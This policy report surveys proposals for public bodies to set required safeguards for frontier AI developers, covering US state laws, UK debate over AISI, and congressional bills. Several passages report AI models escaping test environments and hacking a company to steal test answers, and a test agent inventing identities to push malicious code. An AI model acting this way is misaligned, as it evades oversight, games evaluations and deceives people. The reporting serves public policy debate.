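# Proposals for Regulators or AI Safety Institutes to Define the Safeguards Required of Frontier AI Developers

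## What it means for a public body to define required safeguards

The companies that build the most capable AI models still write most of the safety rules for those models. Since 2023, researchers, advocacy groups and some legislators have proposed giving that job to a public body, which would issue a required safeguard standard, meaning a binding statement of what a company's protective measures must be or achieve. Candidates include the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models and has no regulatory powers; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements; and agencies not yet created.

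A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, but the exact definition differs from law to law. In the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

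A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse, theft or loss of control of a model less likely or less harmful. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring user accounts, adding human review, and securing the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy).

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies at each threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science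 degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users, to keep searching for ways around those classifiers, and to maintain a set of security controls. Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and chose the safeguards.

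### Five degrees of public involvement

Governments can leave that arrangement alone or take over more and more of it.

1. The developer publishes its own framework. A law may oblige the company to publish and to keep its word, but the content stays the company's choice.
2. Government endorses an industry draft. Companies or a standards organisation write the text, and a public authority gives it official standing.
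3. Government checks frameworks against a minimum it wrote. Developers still write their own frameworks and may choose different means, but a regulator can reject one that falls below the public minimum.
4. Government specifies the safeguards. The rule itself names the measure, or the level of protection that the measure has to reach.
5. Government licenses each model. The developer needs permission before release, and perhaps before training.

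The following sections mainly cover proposals of degrees 3 and 4, in which a public body writes the standard. The two degrees differ in how detailed that standard is. Anthropic's policy recommends, for the whole industry, that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. A regulator that adopted this as its minimum would be at degree 3, because developers could choose how to make the argument. For more dangerous models, the same policy suggests security roughly at RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. A regulator that made that level compulsory would be at degree 4.

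Licensing matters here chiefly as a way to enforce a standard, but a government can hold back models without having written one. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that the Trump administration's 2026 restrictions on model releases rest on unspecified criteria.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early full statement of the idea. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper identifies three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning; a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model; and models spread fast, as when users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its limited release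 to researchers. The paper therefore argues that rules that apply only to particular uses of AI would come too late, and that regulation should also cover development.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed a process for setting safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance. Companies would pilot safety practices, a wider group of experts and civil society representatives would turn the good ones into standards, and the standards could later become law. A supervisory authority might then fine or publicly name companies that broke them. The paper proposed licences only for the highest-risk activities and suggested that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. Its suggested first standards were risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts,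 fixed protocols linking a model's assessed risk to the conditions of its release, and monitoring afterwards. It acknowledged that the tests needed to apply such standards were immature and that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

### Compliance and adequacy

An outside examiner can assess whether a developer follows its own framework (compliance) and whether that framework is good enough by a standard set outside the company (adequacy).

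Whether a developer follows its own safety framework is a separate question from whether that framework is adequate. Suppose a framework requires extra protection against biological misuse only once a model can design a new pathogen with no human help. A developer could comply fully with that framework even though most specialists might think the threshold far too high. Another developer might set a more demanding threshold, miss one of its own deadlines, and be in breach despite operating more safely. A law that requires only compliance with a developer's own framework therefore gives developers an incentive to promise less, because they then have fewer commitments to violate.

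A developer's compliance can be checked against its own framework, but judging whether that framework is adequate requires a separate standard that someone has to write. Recent drafts in the US Congress have begun to separate the two tasks. Under the Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, licensed private auditors would examine both, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), defines an "assessment" as a review of a framework's adequacy.

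### What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

Three US states have frontier AI statutes, all based on the same template. They make the previously voluntary framework a legal requirement but let each developer decide what its framework contains.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
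| Developer must publish and follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, of compliance |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Public minimum for the safeguards themselves | None | None | None |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but no clause sets a level that the mitigations must reach.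 Similarly, it must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but the section does not require it to meet any particular one. The developer may also change the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Under SB 53, the state can enforce publication, honesty and consistency. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Promises in a developer's framework were once voluntary, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that they are now legally binding.

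Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantially rewritten one on 27 March 2026, which closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text requires a description "in detail", and the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". A new office in the Department of Financial Services may issue rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. On its face, this does not allow the office to set a minimum level of protection, because the act contains no such minimum to implement.

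Illinois comes closest to an outside check. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the audit as the law's step beyond the other two states, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it as the main addition to a shared template. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the relevant section, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks the developer's compliance with rules that the developer wrote.

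Lawmakers knew they were choosing a modest approach. Analysts for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills and found that, in general, those that mirrored existing industry practice became law and the most ambitious ones failed. The states have enacted much of the reporting that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but hardly any of the standard-setting.

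### The case for public authorship

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies, and specialist groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI. Their central request was that any federal law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for compulsory independent evaluation of models, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

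The signatories cited whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and broke into outside systems. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell what unreleased models can do or whether companies are following their own commitments. They welcomed recent voluntary steps towards transparency but pointed out that companies decide how far those steps go. The argument about conflict of interest, that companies should not write the rules if they gain from weak ones, is simpler and does not depend on any one incident.

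That summer, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* had charged that the three leading developers had all retreated from or "worked around" their safety promises in the previous two years, and that no outside rule had prevented it. It added that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the three state statutes. The claim about proposals is more debatable, because the congressional draft would have had auditors assess adequacy, although requiring developers to undergo an assessment is weaker than requiring them to pass it.

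### How developers have revised and read their own frameworks

ARI's statement lists no episodes to support the charge against the companies. The records of Anthropic and OpenAI can be used to test the charge for those two companies, but not for Google, the third company that ARI counts among the leaders.

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Williams and Freund compared the versions and found that Anthropic had moved protection of model weights against state-level thieves from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the industry, and had stopped specifying safeguards more than one capability level ahead.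 They also found that it had not lowered any safeguards already in place. The earlier promise was less firm than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that one company could not achieve alone, such as the strictest level of model-weight security, which RAND researchers had judged "currently not possible". The underlying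 problem was one of collective action. In Anthropic's view, a developer that stopped to build safeguards while its rivals carried on would lose ground to less careful companies without making the world safer.

These reasons have different implications for regulation. If the problem is that strict safeguards cost too much for any company acting alone, the natural remedy is a rule that binds every company. Anthropic's current policy recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Williams and Freund thought that a company holding this view should be campaigning harder for regulation. If the problem is that nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a public body would face the same problem. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but came to view it more favourably, because they thought honesty about constraints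 was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

OpenAI's case depends more on interpretation. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In the revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a sentence that critics seized on, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI attached the condition that the overall level of risk must not increase.

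In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards at that level against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied the release. OpenAI believed that the model lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. California's attorney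 general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that California's SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In July, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI's framework says that further development should halt at the "Critical" level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several specialists said the models appeared to have reached that level. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but thought it could be disputed because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels"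 and the ones used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached the level. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

ARI's charge holds for Anthropic's future commitments but not for the safeguards it already runs. "Worked around" fairly describes what critics allege about OpenAI, but the February dispute rests on a text that OpenAI itself calls ambiguous. The two OpenAI episodes also show why complying with a rule is hard to separate from writing it, since the company that had to obey the rule was also the first to interpret it. A California court could overrule that interpretation if the attorney general brought a case, but OpenAI could still rewrite the framework for its next model.

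Having a public body write the rules has its own weaknesses, and supporters acknowledge several of them. ARI concedes that the companies have the deepest technical knowledge, so officials may write worse rules than developers could. Rules become outdated quickly in such a fast-changing field, and Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that premature regulation could lock in poor requirements. A public body can also come under the influence of the companies it regulates, especially if it knows less than they do, or become a tool of the politicians who control it.

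## Choosing which public body sets the requirements

A government that wants to define the safeguards itself must first decide which public body will do so. It can turn an existing testing institute into a regulator, keep the institute scientific and create a separate regulator, or give the task to an existing department or agency. Each option has supporters in the United Kingdom, whose government has so far adopted none of them.

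AISI is at the centre of the British debate because it already tests AI models. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led to changes in models before release. AISI relies on companies' goodwill for this work, because it has no legal power to make them share models and only legislation could give it that power, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

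AISI could gain a statutory footing and become an arm's-length body, two legal terms easily mistaken for regulation, and still have no power over developers. A statutory footing means that an Act of Parliament defines a body's functions and ministers cannot close or redirect it on their own. An arm's-length body belongs to the state but runs its daily work without direction from ministers.

### Turning AISI into the regulator

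*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes making AISI an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with authority to license frontier development and to set and enforce safety standards. AISI would issue three kinds of licence.

- A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in New York's law. The applicant would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting a system down.
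- Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers were.
- Companies building applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application did not make the model significantly more capable.

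A data centre running at the compute threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second would take about three years to reach the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the compute licence would also cover sites much too small to train a frontier model on their own.

Some prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems, or any system for which nobody can make a robust safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). Systems would also have to stay within their designated environment, and the regulator could forbid even authorised access to outside networks if it judged the access too broad. A new AI Security Board, informed by a Scientific Advisory Group, would define the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

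ControlAI would thus have one organisation write the standard, test against it, and grant and withdraw permission. The plan gives more detail on who needs permission than on what they must do to get it. The risk plan of a developer applying to train a model would have to match the commitments made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), 16 companies pledged there to assess risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how their safeguards would keep risk below those thresholds, and prepare for the case where a model exceeded them. Under those pledges, the companies choose the thresholds themselves. ControlAI's list of prohibitions is meant to provide public thresholds, but it includes no test for deciding when, for example, a system has surpassed human intelligence. The board would have to write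 most of the standard after it was set up.

ControlAI also writes that the government has already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one, citing the official response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. As ControlAI describes it, that promise would have secured the institute's legal existence but did not cover licensing.

### Keeping AISI scientific, with a regulator beside it

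The Tony Blair Institute made the fullest case for keeping AISI out of regulation in a joint position paper of September 2024, after convening people from industry, academia and civil society. It wanted the law to make AISI an independent technical body with three tasks: advancing the science of evaluation, promoting international standards for safety tools, and supporting outside assessments of developers' practices. AISI would develop the standards that make enforcement possible but leave enforcement to other bodies. The paper compared it to two non-regulatory bodies that companies respect for their technical skill, the National Physical Laboratory in Britain and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States.

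Two British precedents shaped this advice. The National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of health data, is independent of the health department by law and issues only guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, which in the Tony Blair Institute's view made it less effective. The first precedent shows that Parliament can separate expert guidance from enforcement, but not that the separation works for an industry where a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge.

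Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached a similar view of AISI that December. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) reported on a meeting where experts favoured making AISI an arm's-length body because they thought its cooperative approach had been effective so far. The researchers deliberately left open how to add direct regulation, but two possibilities they named were an independent frontier regulator and wider duties for existing bodies.

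The paper is more definite about foreign companies. It proposes that a British regulator accept credible assurances from foreign authorities where it can, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law could apply to any company whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. To encourage developers that publish their models' weights to take part, the paper suggests offering them free evaluations and safety certificates. A regulator that relied on foreign assurances would need less testing capacity of its own, but it would depend on other countries having reliable regulators.

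By 2026 the debate had moved from AISI's status to what happens after AISI finds a problem. On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found it reliant on voluntary cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action. Of the proposed powers, setting release conditions bears most directly on safeguards. For example, the regulator could require a particular level of account monitoring before the public could use a model, whatever the developer's own framework said.

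Oli Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on UK AI regulation, would start instead by enforcing the promises that companies have already made at Seoul, including testing before deployment. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, he argues that rules for the underlying model can reduce the total burden of regulation. The government could ask a few developers once to make their models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), rather than asking thousands of businesses that use the models but cannot fix them. He compares this to the law on cars, which regulates both driving and seatbelts.

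Ritchie's main example is Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic chose which businesses should receive it early to prepare their defences. AISI examined the model's dangerous capabilities, but the British government had no formal say in the plan. He thinks a regulator accountable to Parliament should have chosen those businesses.

Enforcing the Seoul commitments is attractive because the companies can hardly object to being held to their own promises. But the promises mostly concern process, so a law that only made companies keep them would hold them to thresholds they had chosen themselves, much as the American state laws do. Ritchie also asks for minimum standards of reliability, transparency and safety, which someone would still have to write. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that some of the commitments would not translate easily into legal duties,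 and advised against putting any of them into primary legislation.

### Using a department or regulators that already exist

The government has relied on existing regulators. In an April answer, Narayan said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while AISI builds the evidence on risk. Financial regulators would then oversee a bank's use of AI. This suits risks that depend on the setting, because those regulators know their sectors, but it works less well when a model would help an attacker regardless of which business had bought access to it.

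Existing regulators also have fewer resources for the task than AISI. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute contrasted the £10 million that the government had allocated to build up their AI capabilities with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. It reported disagreement over whether a new frontier regulator was needed soon or should wait for a later bill, and mentioned the possibility of interim powers for the relevant secretaries of state. A minister advised by AISI could then impose requirements before Parliament had agreed on a permanent regulator. This would be faster, but a politician with other objectives would make each decision.

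A second weakness became apparent in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, in his first week as prime minister, abolished DSIT, the department ControlAI had chosen to house its regulator. Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the business department took over frontier and emerging technologies, AISI went to a new unit at the centre of government, and other AI work went to the culture department. It was unclear how much of this Narayan, the minister nominally in charge of AI, would oversee. In September ministers still had not decided where to put some parts of DSIT, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

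AISI's new position gives it direct access to the prime minister, who can make other departments listen, but little protection from him. On 30 November, the day he announced a new AI policy, Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on growing risks. Nothing suggests that he influenced the letter's content, but a regulator in that position would struggle to convince a developer, or the opposition, that its decisions were purely technical.

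Accountability to Parliament is a separate problem. In a letter published by UK Parliament in September, a Commons committee chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. This is discourteous of a research body, but a regulator that could block a product would need a firmer duty to answer to Parliament.

### Can one body test and regulate?

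Combining the roles would save scarce expertise. The people who found a way around a model's safeguards could specify what a better safeguard must achieve, and their organisation could require it. Developers would deal with one body instead of two, and nobody would need to repeat the tests. The best argument for combining the roles is that AISI can advise a company to fix a problem but cannot make it do so, a gap the Ada Lovelace Institute identified. A separate regulator with a duty to act on AISI's findings could also close that gap, though more slowly.

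ControlAI does not measure what a combined body would save. The 2026 reorganisation gives a rough indication of how much extra work separation creates. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant whom Ball quoted, expected that people in technology policy would have to speak to three times as many officials as before. She made this forecast in the first week of a disruptive change, and a settled arrangement between two permanent bodies might create much less extra work.

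Opponents of a combined body worry that developers would be less candid with it. A developer might show unfinished models and admit doubts about its safeguards to a research partner that can only offer advice. If the same officials could refuse a licence or impose a penalty, the company's lawyers would have reason to limit what its engineers disclosed. The Tony Blair Institute asserts that becoming a regulator would undermine AISI's trusted position, but gives no example of a company that withheld information for this reason. Companies have cooperated with AISI, which has no regulatory powers, but showing that they did so because it has none would require a comparison with an institute that has them.

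Ritchie takes the candour argument seriously and responds by proposing separate bodies with strict limits on the information they share. He says that financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the competition and communications regulators. These analogies make the arrangement plausible, but they don't measure what companies disclose under it.

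He also doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. Companies currently get a useful free service from AISI, but a warning about a new risk could later help someone sue them for negligence, and their incentive to share may weaken as models become more dangerous. AISI's lack of regulatory powers did not prevent it from losing access to new models in September 2026, though the cause was different. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before AISI regained access.

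Supporters of separation disagree about how much AISI should tell regulators. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to share relevant findings with sector regulators so that they could hold developers to account, whereas Ritchie wants strict limits on sharing. If AISI passes on what it learns, companies have almost as much reason to be cautious about giving it information as they would with a combined body, but if it doesn't, the regulator has to learn the same things again. Giving the regulator its own power to compel access, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, would ease this conflict. AISI could then publish test methods and keep companies' information confidential while the regulator gathered evidence for its decisions, although this would require a second group of skilled testers.

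AISI's own testing provides a further reason for separation. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access and without the developers' protective classifiers, to measure the models' full abilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

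AISI disclosed the incident. But if it were also the regulator, it would have to judge whether its own containment had been adequate, and it might be slow to impose a containment rule that it had just broken on developers. It would face a similar conflict over safeguards, because it already suggests mitigations to companies and would later have to decide whether those mitigations were good enough. These conflicts are easier to demonstrate than the loss of candour, and are the stronger reason to keep the final decision outside the testing institute. A separate board within the same organisation could reduce them. ControlAI's AI Security Board might do this if its members did not run the tests, but the plan does not require that.

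Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way for AISI to influence requirements without becoming a regulator. AISI could help define what an evaluator must be able to do before checking AI for critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that qualified. The government would then buy assurance only from those firms. This would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit beyond research. The requirements would apply to evaluators rather than directly to developers, and a developer that did not sell to the government could ignore the scheme.

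### How the British government's position moved

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By that September, the Tony Blair Institute noted, the press was reporting plans for a bill that would make the voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The government later promised the statutory footing that ControlAI cites, but it had not passed such a bill by December 2026.

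Ministers became more open to legislation in the summer of 2026. On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In August, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, he told Reuters that the government would "of course" look at regulation if it became the right tool, but warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* (2026). He also stressed that only Britain and the United States saw frontier models before release, which was an argument for keeping that arrangement.

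Pressure from Parliament grew in September. At an event there on the 7th, speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI, according to Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026). A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates regulation as a whole. The committee wanted the law to ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk, and place responsibility on the developers best able to prevent harm. Its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

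This regulator would have a much wider job than the one Ritchie or ControlAI describes. The committee's examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and the automated discipline of workers, as well as the behaviour of the underlying models. A single body could trace responsibility from developer to user and prevent gaps between regulators. But it would need experts in both discrimination law and protection against biological misuse, and a large number of individual complaints might leave it less time for rare catastrophic risks.

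Narayan resisted, saying at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position", according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Copyright law would in any case set no safeguards for models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

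In November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, addressed frontier models directly. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to halt deployment. The committee concluded that decisions about acceptable risks and "the safeguards required to manage them" must ultimately rest with government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. It also wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation that had made AISI's work possible. As in the wider debate, that aim is in tension with having government set the requirements.

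Burnham began abroad. At the United Nations in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, hours after President Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the compact's four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public must be confident that AI serves good purposes. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

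Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that international agreement would come before a domestic bill. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he did so because of the risk that rules made by Britain alone would restrict access to technology developed overseas. He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

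Reynolds has a point about leverage, since companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models and could delay a British release. But Britain has also lost access without passing any law. AISI's testing was interrupted, and Ritchie notes that the US government at one point blocked people outside America from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release. Unlike Reynolds, Ritchie argues that a regulator would give Britain something to bargain with. Neither has evidence of how a developer would respond to a British requirement. Under the government's chosen order, AISI is now drafting international standards that no British body has the power to enforce on a frontier developer.

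### The same choice in the United States

CAISI sits in the Department of Commerce, and a law could give it regulatory powers there. ControlAI's US version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would instead move CAISI out of the department and make it an independent agency with the same three licences. The president would nominate a panel of commissioners, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from regulated companies could fund the agency, as they partly fund the Food and Drug Administration.

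ControlAI concedes that its preferred location has drawbacks as well as benefits. In a footnote, it accepts Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a coordinating committee of several agencies as alternatives. It rules out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

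Keeping the regulator in the Commerce Department would preserve CAISI's staff and its agreements with developers, and keep it close to NIST's experience in writing technical standards. But the regulator would remain under a cabinet secretary who serves the president and whose department promotes American business. The Department of Energy's national laboratories work on nuclear weapons and other hazards that a company may be unable to assess safely or legally, and the department already sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories with matching safeguards. Moving the regulator there would improve its technical knowledge of some dangers, but would not add much political protection, because that department also answers to a cabinet secretary.

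*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Working jointly would combine knowledge that no single department has, but any participating agency could delay the result, and six months is a short time to settle their disagreements.

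An independent commission would be the best protected from a change of president, because a new president could not replace all its members at once through ordinary appointments. That protection would be weaker if the president could easily dismiss commissioners, an issue ControlAI's brief does not discuss. Charging fees would make the commission less dependent on yearly funding decisions in Congress, but there are so few frontier developers that a handful of companies would supply most of the money. The commission would also have to recruit or transfer specialists before it could set a standard, while a regulator inside the Commerce Department could begin with the people CAISI already employs.

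## Giving a body the legal power: proposals in the US Congress

Wherever in government Congress puts an AI regulator, the regulator can order a developer to change its safeguards only if a statute gives it that power. Members of Congress have proposed several such statutes since 2025, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026. The proposals differ mainly in who decides whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and in whether a developer with inadequate safeguards breaks the law.

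| Proposal | Developers with the heaviest duties | Public body | Who decides what is good enough | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Revenue above $500 million | CAISI | Licensed private assessors; CAISI's own guidelines are voluntary | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced, July 2026) | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks; licensed private assessors judge adequacy | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order |
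| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Anyone developing a model above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Congress, later, on the department's advice | At least $1 million a day |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks (September 2026) | Developers of the most capable models | Under negotiation | A general duty of care, with details under negotiation | Government could block a release |

Of these four, only the FRONTIER Act expressly lets a public official write minimum requirements, and its wording could be read to mean that developers need not meet them.

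### The Great American AI Act: voluntary guidelines and private assessors

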